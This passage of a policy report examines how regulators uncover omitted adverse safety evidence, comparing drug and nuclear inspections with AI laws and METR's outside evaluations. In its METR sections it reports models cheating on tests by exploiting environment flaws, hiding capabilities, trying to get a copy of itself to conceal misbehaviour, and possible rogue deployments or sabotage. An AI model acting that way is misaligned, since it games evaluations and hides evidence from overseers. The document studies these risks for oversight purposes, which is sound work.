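More than half the inspections were of doctors. This makes sense for finding omissions because hospitals keep their own notes on each patient, which an inspector can compare with what the doctor reported to the company. Common findings include failure to record or report side effects and, in the blood-level studies, laboratories rejecting a run of measurements without justification. The developer would have done something close to this with its pilot if its explanation about the filter were wrong.

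Half of the laboratory inspections found something to correct, but the common problems were missing procedures, poorly calibrated equipment and unauthorised departures from the study plan. The FDA's list of common problems does not include studies missing from an application. These inspectors mainly check whether a laboratory did its work properly, and they will find a missing study only if they compare the applicant's list of studies with the laboratory's master schedule. The counts also cannot show how common omissions are, because the FDA does not pick its inspections at random.

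The FDA has struggled to hire enough people to carry out inspections. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reports in *FDA Should Evaluate Its Efforts to Recruit and Retain Its Inspection Workforce* (2024) that inspections of clinical research peaked in the 2017 financial year and then declined. FDA officials blamed the pandemic and a shortage of investigators, and GAO found that the agency had more vacant investigator posts than filled ones from 2018 to 2023. Becker's Hospital Review reports in *FDA inspections in hospitals on decline due to shortages* that the FDA could not complete about 30% of one common type of inspection in the time requested. Investigators also said they were frustrated that the problems they found did not lead to serious classifications.

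Penalties fall mostly on the people who run trials, who are seldom the applicants. According to Hogan Lovells' *FDA BIMO inspection trends*, all ten warning letters that the FDA sent under this programme in 2025 went to clinical investigators. A company that left out a whole trial would risk little from an inspection of a hospital in a trial it did report.

### Inspectors who work at the site

The NRC goes further and stations at least two of its own inspectors at every operating nuclear plant. These resident inspectors see the plant daily and can follow up a problem while it is happening. This makes it harder for a company to hide something than if inspectors only made announced visits twice a year.

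NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) puts the baseline programme at 2,012 inspection hours a year for a typical two-reactor site, including visits by regional specialists. That is about one person's working year. On 25 March 2026 the commissioners voted for changes that, with others already made or proposed, cut baseline hours by 38% (NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*). The site keeps its two resident inspectors. If the cut fell evenly, the typical site would get about 1,250 hours.

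The staff had evidence for the cut. The annual number of events that could have led to serious accidents has fallen by about 60% since 2000, and emergency shutdowns have roughly halved since the programme's first five years. In its assessments for 2025, NRC (2026) placed 90 of the 95 operating reactors in the highest performance category.

A fall in the number of violations that inspectors find is much weaker evidence of safety, because the number depends on how hard they look. The NRC separates problems that inspectors discovered from those that came to light by affecting the plant. Discoveries by inspectors reached a low in 2020, when the pandemic limited inspections, and rose again as inspections recovered, so the low presumably didn't mean that the plants were safer that year. The NRC's *Semiannual Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* records 364 violations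 of the lowest severity at reactors in the 2025 financial year, down from 457 the year before. Some of that drop may also come from looking less, because inspectors switched to checking the minimum number of samples in July 2025. Another seven violations that year were tied to findings of low to moderate safety significance, and none to anything worse.

NRC staff recommended ending the separate procedure that inspectors have used to verify the performance data plants report, and moving its main elements into other procedures, because it had produced very few findings and inspectors thought it took too much time for its safety value. It is hard to know whether the companies reported honestly because they are honest or because somebody checked. A regulator can only find out by ending the checks, but it would then lose the means of noticing if companies stopped reporting honestly.

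Resident inspectors can miss things too. An inspector at a reactor may never see a calculation kept at the reactor designer's offices. One who spends years among the same people may also come to share their confidence, so the NRC limits how long an inspector can stay at a plant. An inspector working at an AI developer could attend the meeting where the team decided that the pilot didn't count, and learn things there that she couldn't learn from reading the file later. But she would need to understand the tests well enough to recognise what she was hearing, and a new regulator would have to compete with the developers to hire such people.

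### Testing the system independently

The regulator can also test the system itself instead of relying on the file, as the researchers who exposed VW did. Independent testing will catch a false claim whether or not anyone at the company knew it was false, so it would also have helped with the Nimrod.

Independent testing works best for common weaknesses. Suppose ten methods of attack are worth trying, the developer has tried them all, and two work. If the regulator's team has time for three of the ten, chosen at random, it has a 53% chance of including at least one that works. If two methods out of 100 work, the chance falls to 6%. The developer may have spent months finding the two failures, and a regulator with two weeks should not expect to repeat the work. She would learn of them much faster if the developer disclosed them. A system may also behave differently when it can tell that it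 is being tested, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did in emissions tests.

A successful attack gives the regulator a specific weakness to look for in the developer's files, though it does not show that the developer knew of it.

Mie and Rudén suggest a more radical version, in which authorities, not companies, commission the safety studies. The authority would know of every study because it had ordered it, and the company could not influence the design. The company could still run a private trial first and withdraw a product that did badly, but a safety regulator does not need to stop companies from withdrawing dangerous products. A public body would have to choose and manage the tests, even if applicants paid for them. For AI, it would also have to keep up with methods that change every few months.

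### Asking the people who know

Some adverse information is never written down, so a regulator can get it only by asking people. British health and safety inspectors can require anyone who may have relevant information to answer questions and sign a declaration that the answers are true. Prosecutors cannot use the answers against the person who gave them, which removes one reason to stay silent. The witness may choose one companion to attend, and the inspector decides who else may be present.

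In the invented example, suppose 50 people work on the model and five know about the two failed exercises. If the regulator interviews ten of the 50 at random, there is a 69% chance that she meets at least one of the five. If each of them would tell her only half the time, her chance of learning about the failures falls to 42%. She can raise it by interviewing the red team first. People can easily answer "Is anything missing?" with a polite no. If she instead shows each person the developer's list and asks which of their tests aren't on it, anyone hiding a test has to lie about something specific. Their answers also give her a second list for the two-list estimate.

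Ten interviews might take a regulator a week, far less time than a year of inspections. But they work badly if the company has prepared everyone, or if nobody knows the whole story, as with the contractor and the software engineer who each knew half.

An insider can also come forward without being interviewed. Laws protect employees who do, and some provide for a reward. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. Under the False Claims Act, which covers fraud against the US government, a whistleblower can receive up to 30% of what the government recovers. The MORSECORP case was a whistleblower case under this act.

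The effect on deterrence could be large. If four people know about a hidden result and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one reports it is 19%. If ten people know, it is 40%. At a 40% chance of detection, the sanction needed to deter the developer from hiding a bad result that would cost it $50 million falls from $500 million to about $125 million, provided the regulator can prove what the insider tells her. A company might respond by telling fewer people, which would do harm because engineers who don't know about a problem cannot fix it.

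Rewards have other drawbacks. An employee paid a share of the fine may earn more by waiting until the offence has grown. Regulators also have to investigate reports from people who are mistaken or who have a grudge. And an insider can report only what she recognises as adverse.

### What the company told someone else

A company that leaves something out of one file may have put it in another. In the US patent case *Therasense*, the undisclosed information was in briefs to the European Patent Office, and in a later case it was in an application to the FDA.

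In 2012, Belcher Pharmaceuticals asked the FDA to approve an injectable form of adrenaline without the usual preservatives. The drug breaks down differently depending on how acidic the solution is. In its application, Belcher called a pH range of 2.8 to 3.3 "old", since a Swiss product already used it, and proposed a lower range for manufacturing. When the FDA asked for more data, Belcher's consultants advised it to go back to the old range to avoid a delay, and it did.

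In 2014 Belcher's chief executive applied for a patent that claimed the same range. The examiner objected that the range was obvious. Belcher replied that it had "unexpectedly" proved "critical" to keeping the drug stable, and the examiner allowed the patent for that reason. The company's chief science officer had worked on both applications and knew of an earlier product within the range, but he didn't tell the patent office. A trial judge found that he meant to deceive the office and that the patent was unenforceable, and the Federal Circuit agreed on appeal in *Belcher Pharmaceuticals, LLC v. Hospira, Inc* (2021).

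The FDA and the patent office each had one of Belcher's two inconsistent statements, but neither agency compared them. The inconsistency came to light only because Belcher sued a rival, Hospira, which then had a reason to investigate. Two senators complained to the patent office soon afterwards, according to Cooley's *Inconsistent Positions at FDA and USPTO Render Patent Unenforceable* (2021).

An AI regulator could ask for whatever the developer has told investors, insurers, large customers and other governments about the same model, and compare it with the safety case. These readers often want to hear about problems. An insurer, for instance, wants to know about every incident. The comparison takes a few days of reading and requires agreements that let agencies share confidential files. It will miss anything the company has told nobody, and a company that expects the comparison may make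 all its statements equally vague.

### Combining checks

Combining methods helps only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose a search of the logs, a review of invoices and a round of interviews would each miss a given hidden test half the time. If the misses were independent, all three would miss it one time in eight. But a manager's single decision to run the test on a private machine, pay nobody and tell two friends would keep it out of both the logs and the invoices, leaving interviews as almost the only check.

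A regulator with a small staff could start with the methods that take only days. She could ask the developer for a list of every exercise on the model, check it against contractors' invoices and the largest runs in the logs, and show it to the red team. If she found a mismatch, she would know where to spend more time.

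## What must AI developers declare to governments today?

As of early December 2026, no AI law in force requires a developer to certify that it has disclosed everything that could undermine its safety claims. The laws require developers to publish safety frameworks, summarise their risk assessments and report certain incidents, and they penalise some false statements. California came closest to requiring a personal certificate with its 2024 bill SB 1047. A regulator who proposed a candour attestation for AI would probably face the objections that the bill's opponents raised.

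### The certificate in SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047 to reduce the risk of catastrophes caused by the largest AI models. An early version required developers to decide, before training a model, whether they could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability, such as making it significantly easier to create a biological weapon that caused mass casualties. A developer that could do so had to certify that conclusion under penalty of perjury to a new agency, the Frontier Model Division, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), its analysis for an April hearing.

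Developers cannot be sure what a model will be able to do before they train it, so this version of the bill also protected those who made honest mistakes. A developer whose prediction was wrong still counted as compliant if the prediction had been reasonable and made in good faith, and if the developer reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the bill's other requirements. This gave developers a reason to report errors quickly, as the NRC's leniency does for companies that promptly correct a filing.

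By the summer the certificate had changed. The text in the California Legislature's *CA SB1047* required a certificate of compliance within 30 days of a model's release and another every year. The chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign the annual certificate under penalty of perjury. It had to include:

- the critical harms that the model could reasonably cause or enable, and the result of the developer's own assessment
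- the risk that following the developer's safety protocol would not be enough to prevent those harms
- how the officer had checked compliance, including the materials she had reviewed, the tests that supported the certificate, and contact details for any third parties she had relied on.

From 2028 the developer also had to attach its latest outside audit report.

This certificate would have helped in the invented example, in which two of ten red-team exercises defeated the developer's safeguards. An officer who knew about those two could not honestly have written that the safeguards were very unlikely to fail. If she had never heard of them, she could have written it honestly, but she would have had to list what she had read, and a regulator who saw eight red-team reports on the list could have asked whether there were others. The regulator would still have had to think of that question,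 because the officer did not have to certify that she had disclosed every adverse result.

### Would mistakes have sent developers to prison?

Opponents of the bill focused on the word "perjury". In *SB 1047 what you need to know with Anjney Midha*, the venture capital firm a16z warned that developers could go to jail for misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the new agency. A letter organised by the startup accelerator Y Combinator went further, claiming that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", as Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported.

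The claim in the letter was wrong. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) explains that to convict someone of perjury in California, prosecutors must prove that she wilfully stated as true something she knew was false. Wiener replied to both firms that "Good faith mistakes are not perjury", and neither are incorrect predictions about how a model will perform. The warning from a16z was closer to the law, because a deliberate misrepresentation could have been perjury, but a reader could easily have thought the warning also covered accidental misrepresentations.

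*California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* made a better objection. The certificate had to describe the harms that a model might reasonably cause, but even leading researchers are unsure what those are. The article questioned how a team of developers could identify these harms and declare them under penalty of perjury.

In law, an honest estimate doesn't become a lie when it turns out to be wrong. The Fourth Circuit treated the opinion of VEPCO's consultant in much the same way. But an officer might reasonably dislike swearing to an estimate that a prosecutor would read after a disaster. Brookings notes that some people feared an ambitious prosecutor could abuse the clause. The officer also had to certify compliance with the whole section, which prohibited releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk", so she was swearing to a judgement about risk as well as to facts.

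A certificate listing every red-team exercise would largely have avoided this problem, because the officer would have had to vouch only for what her company had done. Supporters and opponents of the perjury clause were arguing about a document that mixed the two kinds of statement.

Perjury also requires knowledge, so the clause could not have applied to an officer whose colleagues had told her nothing. The bill partly addressed this by requiring her to describe her search. If she claimed to have interviewed the red team but had not, she would have knowingly made a false statement.

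### The civil statement and the veto

Wiener removed the perjury clause from SB 1047 in August 2024. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, described the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The certificates became "statements of compliance", and developers would send them to the state's Attorney General because the amendments also removed the Frontier Model Division. A developer that lied in one would be subject to existing law on filing false documents with a public agency.

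Brookings thought this change might make little difference, since prosecutors rarely charge perjury and even more rarely win a conviction. The acquittal of HealthSouth's founder, who had signed the company's accounts, supports that view. Still, the amended bill had no personal sanction comparable to prison.

Another August amendment probably did more to weaken the bill's ability to secure candour. Under the earlier text, any violation from 2026 onwards could bring a civil penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, those limits were $10 million and $30 million. The amended text kept the percentages but applied them only when a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent risk. A developer could have filed a false statement without risking that penalty if neither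 condition applied. Brookings reports that the AI developer Anthropic asked for this change.

The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), still required an officer to sign the same three-part statement. It brought the annual outside audits forward to 2026 and gave auditors access to unredacted material. It also required developers to keep records of the tests "used in the assessment" for as long as the model was available, plus five years. That wording left a gap, because a developer that discounted its faulty pilot could say it had not used the pilot in its assessment.

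Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, and no AI law in force has revived the officer's statement.

### What California requires now

Newsom signed a narrower bill by Wiener, SB 53, exactly a year later (AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) gives the date of enactment), and it took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill in its last weeks, sets out what they have to declare:

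- They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- With each new frontier model, they must publish summaries of the risk assessments they carried out under the framework, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved.
- Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally.
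- They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This duty also applies to smaller frontier developers.

SB 53 does not require anyone to sign these documents as accurate or complete. It also does not require independent audits, because legislators removed a provision that would have required them from 2030.

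Developers may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. The word "misleading" makes this prohibition broader than perjury, which does not cover literally true answers under *Bronston*. If the developer in the example reported that its safeguards had held in eight red-team exercises and left out the other two, the Attorney General could argue that its summary was misleading.

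The developer would have several replies. The ban excludes statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. The developer might argue that the two attacks were unrealistic, or that they yielded only information that anyone could find elsewhere, which SB 53 excludes from catastrophic risk. Because a developer largely decides what its own framework covers, it might also say that it had not run those exercises under its framework and so did not have to summarise them.

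The good-faith exception protects a statement only if it was reasonable as well as sincere. A company could believe its summary and still have been unreasonable if it never asked its red team for results. On this point SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047's perjury clause, which could not have applied to an officer who didn't know a statement was false.

SB 53's duty to report incidents would not help with the two exercises, because a successful attack by a red team fits none of the law's four categories of incident. Two of these are theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and loss of control of a model. Legislators narrowed the definition late in the process, so these count only if they cause death or injury. The other two are harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to evade its controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic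 risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. SB 53 also allows a developer to amend an incident report when it learns more, but does not require it to.

SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing critical risks if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law. An employee on the red team could therefore tell the Attorney General about the two missing exercises. However, developers often give red-teaming to contractors, and according to the committee's analysis, amendments removed contractors from these protections. SB 1047 had covered contractors.

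During the bill's passage, the maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million per violation. A developer that gained $50 million by hiding a bad result, as in the earlier example, would keep $49 million even if it were certain to be caught. The fine alone therefore cannot deter a company that cares only about money, though publicity, lawsuits and lost customers might.

### New York, Illinois and the checkers' credentials

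Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours, rather than 15 days, to report a safety incident. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A regulator with its own staff is better placed than California's emergency office to ask follow-up questions. But even a $3 million fine is small compared with the $50 million in the example.

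Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits, which California's legislators dropped. However, an auditor who sees only the developer's safety file could approve all eight favourable reports.

Two Californian bills from 2025 dealt with who should do the checking. The original version of SB 813 proposed that private bodies approved by the Attorney General certify AI developers, and that certified developers get some protection in personal injury lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors. Rules like these can keep out auditors who are unqualified or have conflicts of interest.

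### The European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand information about frontier models and fine developers for incomplete answers, a power American states lack. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce serious risks. They must also keep technical documentation and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The Commission can request this documentation and any other information it needs to judge compliance, and it can test the model itself or appoint experts to do so.

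Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer that intentionally or negligently supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in response to a request. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of about $17 billion could be fined up to roughly $500 million, the sum needed for deterrence in the example, but one with a turnover of $1 billion could be fined at most $30 million.

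The Commission judges whether information is "incomplete" against what it requested, so this rule falls short of a duty of candour. If it asked for all red-team results and the developer supplied only some, the developer would have broken the law, even if the omission was only negligent. If it asked only for evidence that the safeguards work, the developer could argue that the same partial results were a complete answer. The Act mostly lacks a duty to volunteer adverse information.

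A Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025 comes closer to such a duty. Signing the Code is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act, and most of the largest ones have signed at least its chapter on safety. They promise to give the AI Office a model report by the time they release a model in the EU. The report has to:

- justify the developer's conclusion that the model's risks are acceptable, including its margin of safety
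- describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- explain how the developer identified, analysed and reduced the risks, including the results of its evaluations
- include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- include any available reports from outside evaluators.

A model report is close to a safety case. Under the second item, the developer is asked to name the foreseeable defeaters of its own case, and the random samples make it harder to submit only the transcripts that look good. The samples cannot reveal an evaluation that the developer never mentions, though, and the developer initially decides which evaluations are relevant. The two exercises would clearly be relevant, but the company might convince itself that the faulty pilot was not.

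The Code also requires a developer to revise its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the report's justification. A successful attack a month after release would normally trigger this duty. The Code doesn't require a named officer to certify that the report is complete, so the AI Office would have to pursue the company rather than an individual officer.

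### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord with President Trump. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* describes its four layers of control:

- Each company monitors its models during training and use, particularly for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for signs that a model could gain unintended access to computer systems.
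- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the same things.
- An independent committee of the board oversees both sets of reports.

The accord's structure resembles the one Sarbanes-Oxley imposed on company accounts, but it lacks the officers' certificates and the legal force. The accord creates no penalties and no role for a supervising agency. Trump called it "morally binding", and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that he described the approach as "self-policing".

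Under the accord, an auditor who found the two failed exercises would report them to the board's committee, which would make sure that managers repaired the safeguards. This would make the model safer, but the accord does not require the auditor or the board to tell the government about such failures.

After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies had agreed to set up their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They are to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and aim for a board committee to meet by then to review compliance. The accord itself sets no technical standards for what an auditor must test, so two companies could both comply with audits of very different depth.

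### Bills and investigations in Washington

The most detailed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act*, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. It includes a certificate about omissions, but an outside verifier signs it instead of the developer.

Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. At least every six months, the verifier would report to the department and the company at the same time on the company's handling of catastrophic risk. A senior official at the verifier would sign each report and certify that it "does not omit any material information". If new information invalidated an earlier finding, the verifier would have seven days to report that.

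The developer would have to give the verifier access to records, staff and systems "upon request", and the verifier would report any material limit on access. But a verifier that had never heard of the two exercises would not know to ask about them. It could certify in good faith that its report omitted nothing material, just as a client of IBT could have vouched for studies that the laboratory had faked. The verifier's certificate therefore depends on what the developer tells it, but the developer, which knows what exists, signs nothing about completeness.

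Other parts of the bill would put more direct pressure on the developer. Its public report on each new model would have to cover "each" assessment of catastrophic risk it carried out under its framework, with the results. That wording leaves developers less room than SB 53's to choose which assessments to report. The developer also could not knowingly "convey a false impression" on any required subject. The eight favourable reports would convey one, but the government would have to prove that the developer knew this, and the developer could plead good faith. Smaller frontier developers, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a yearly audit of whether they follow their frameworks.

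The bill does require developers to file a "disclosure statement", but this covers the company's name, offices, owners and contacts, not its safety evidence.

A developer would face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately. If a court held that a misleading report was a continuing violation until the developer corrected it, the maximum penalty would reach $500 million after 500 days. The developer would therefore have a financial reason to correct the report early, which SB 53's flat cap does not provide.

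The FRONTIER Act is not law. Trahan has been rewriting it and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help to build other models with little human involvement. It would also let stricter state laws stand, whereas the original bill would have stopped states from imposing new substantive obligations on subjects such as audits. Trahan had published a summary but no full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any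 law as uncertain while Trump is president.

Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a model. Companies would have to report incidents to the department within 15 days and would face penalties of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. These are the largest daily penalties in the American proposals described here. The bill covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Developers would therefore not have to report the two failures. It might not even have covered the breach at the AI platform Hugging Face that preceded the bill, because the agent responsible was taking part in an internal OpenAI test.

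The executive branch has used existing powers instead. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) predicts that the agency will compel documents and testimony from executives. American consumer law can treat a misleading omission as deception, so the FTC could pursue a company that advertised its safeguards and hid their failures. But such a case would be about what the company told the public, and the FTC would usually bring it after release. A federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is also considering how existing liability laws apply to AI, and its report is due around the start of February 2027.

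### Who volunteers, who signs and who checks

None of these regimes requires a developer to certify that its disclosure is complete. SB 1047 would have required a senior officer to assess whether the safeguards might fail and describe how the assessment was done, but not to certify that nothing had been left out. The FRONTIER Act has the right wording about omissions but applies it to the verifier, not the developer. The EU's Code calls for the most information about weaknesses, but nobody has to sign for it personally.

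| Regime | Must the developer volunteer adverse information? | Does a named person sign? | Who checks? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Partly: risk that safeguards may fail; incidents within 72 hours | Yes, chief technology officer or above | Yearly outside auditor; Attorney General | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30%, only after harm or imminent risk |
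| California SB 53, in force | Partly: assessments under its own framework; incidents, mostly only after harm | No | Emergency office reviews incident reports; Attorney General can sue | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Mainly incidents, within 72 hours | No | Office in the state's financial regulator | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act, in force | Serious incidents; most other information on request | No | European Commission, which can test models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
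| EU Code of Practice, voluntary | Largely: evaluation results and conditions that would defeat the safety argument | No | AI Office; outside evaluators, with exceptions | None of its own; the Act's fines still apply |
| White House accord, voluntary | Not to the government | No | Auditor hired by the company; board committee | None |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced, not law | Partly: each assessment under its framework; incidents within 72 hours | Outside auditor and verifier sign, not the developer | Yearly auditor; licensed verifier for the largest companies; Commerce Department | $1 million per violation per day |

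## What have outside reviewers of AI developers relied on, and what could they check?

OpenAI has given written assurances about its disclosures to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, although no law requires this. The assurances METR obtains are the nearest working example of a candour attestation in AI, but METR could check few of them. Outside reviewers have since gained much more access, though developers still control part of what they see and publish.

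### Assurances that METR took on trust

METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The result will be too low if the developer has withheld a tool that improves the model, or if training has led the model to hide what it can do. METR cannot see either from outside, so when it tested GPT-5 before its release in August 2025, it sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made it more confident that its results were not misleading.

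In November 2025 METR published a summary of OpenAI's assurances about a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR's own evidence bore on some of them but could not settle any:

| What OpenAI asserted | Related evidence METR had | What METR would have needed to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Training put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning | 81 transcripts that included the model's reasoning | Training records |
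| The abilities METR measured fit the growth in computing power used for training | A time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the trend | Figures for that computing power |
| OpenAI had shared every technique and tool known to drastically improve performance | Two alternative set-ups, which seemed to do worse than METR's own | A view of OpenAI's internal tools |
| OpenAI knew of no evidence that would directly contradict METR's core results | Other test scores, which OpenAI supplied | OpenAI's own test records |
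| OpenAI was not relying on the model for critical safety work | None, since tests of a model cannot show how a company uses it | Records of internal use |

METR wrote that it had not independently verified these statements and had assumed they were true.

The assurance about contradictory evidence comes closest to a candour attestation. In the invented example, the developer could not honestly have given this assurance, because the two successful attacks would contradict a claim that the safeguards hold. But it could have given the assurance and withheld the engineer's memo, because the memo's argument that the exercises were too easy contradicts no result. The word "known" also leaves open who at OpenAI had to know, and METR's summary does not name a signatory or describe a search. The assurance about techniques is narrower still, because it would not cover a tool that improved performance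 noticeably but not "drastically".

METR sent the checklist on 5 November and had answers to the most critical parts by 10 November. Two days later, OpenAI warned METR that a bug might have affected the version it was testing and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR based its report on results collected after the warning. A duty to update is meant to produce warnings like this one, but METR's timeline lists no second set of answers to the checklist.

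METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text of its report. The two organisations had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR states that the review changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

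OpenAI described similar terms for outside testers in general in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). Testers could publish freely about models that were already public, but pre-release results were confidential or needed approval. OpenAI had the final say on which excerpts from a tester's report went into its system card, the document that accompanies a new model. A regulator who finds an outside tester quoted in a safety case should therefore ask for the whole report.

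METR does not risk losing a fee, because it accepts no payment for this work, according to its *Featured Research*. But developers do give it access to models and credits for running them.

### From one model to a whole company

Testing one model before release reveals little about how a company uses its models internally. For example, METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did not address whether a model could sabotage its developer's work, partly because a convincing answer might have needed much deeper cooperation with OpenAI.

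METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning agents that run without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small rogue deployment but could not make it hard to shut down.

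METR sent the companies a draft of the public report a week before publication as a courtesy. They could not veto the report, but they could redact non-public information about themselves. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

That statement resembles a candour attestation, except that the reviewer makes it. Someone other than the company tells readers that nothing important is missing, but they depend on METR's judgement of what is important, which METR calls subjective. METR also admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected its choices. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and dropped some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

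A more serious weakness was that any company could withdraw without the public knowing until it had approved the use of its non-public information. The public could not have distinguished a company that withdrew for fear of a bad finding from one that never took part. In economic models of disclosure, this ambiguity lets people with bad news stay silent with little penalty. METR presumably could not have recruited all four companies on stricter terms, since participation was voluntary.

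Five weeks after publishing that report, METR was again working under a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave it updated answers to the main claims in the questionnaire from the *Frontier Risk Report*.

This time the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up, by exploiting flaws in the test environment or using methods that the task ruled out. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, about 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures reliable. It based its conclusion that the model was not far beyond its rivals on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, so the conclusion depended more on the developer's word.

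OpenAI volunteered adverse information to METR about internal incidents, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found this reassuring, because a company that catches and reports overt misbehaviour would probably notice something worse. The inference is reasonable, but it assumes that OpenAI passed on most of what it found, which METR could not check from outside.

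METR lists a second risk assessment exercise for August to October 2026. The terms had changed again by October, when METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

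METR had the right to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it. An outsider therefore cannot judge whether METR interpreted it well, but a regulator entitled to the unredacted version could.

### Reviewing the developer's own argument

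METR has also reviewed risk reports that Anthropic wrote about itself, which is closer to what a regulator does with a safety case. The first, from October 2025, concerned the risk that Anthropic's models might sabotage its work. METR published two more reviews in March and May 2026.

For the first review, METR used existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. For a later one, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it used five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version, answers to more than two dozen questions, and a draft of Anthropic's internal review.

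The internal review is probably the most useful of these for finding omissions. Staff who criticise a report know which tests went badly and which assumptions their colleagues argued over. Documents written before the outside reviewer arrived are harder to tailor than answers to her questions. But as with a register of doubts, staff might write less frankly if they expected outsiders to read the review.

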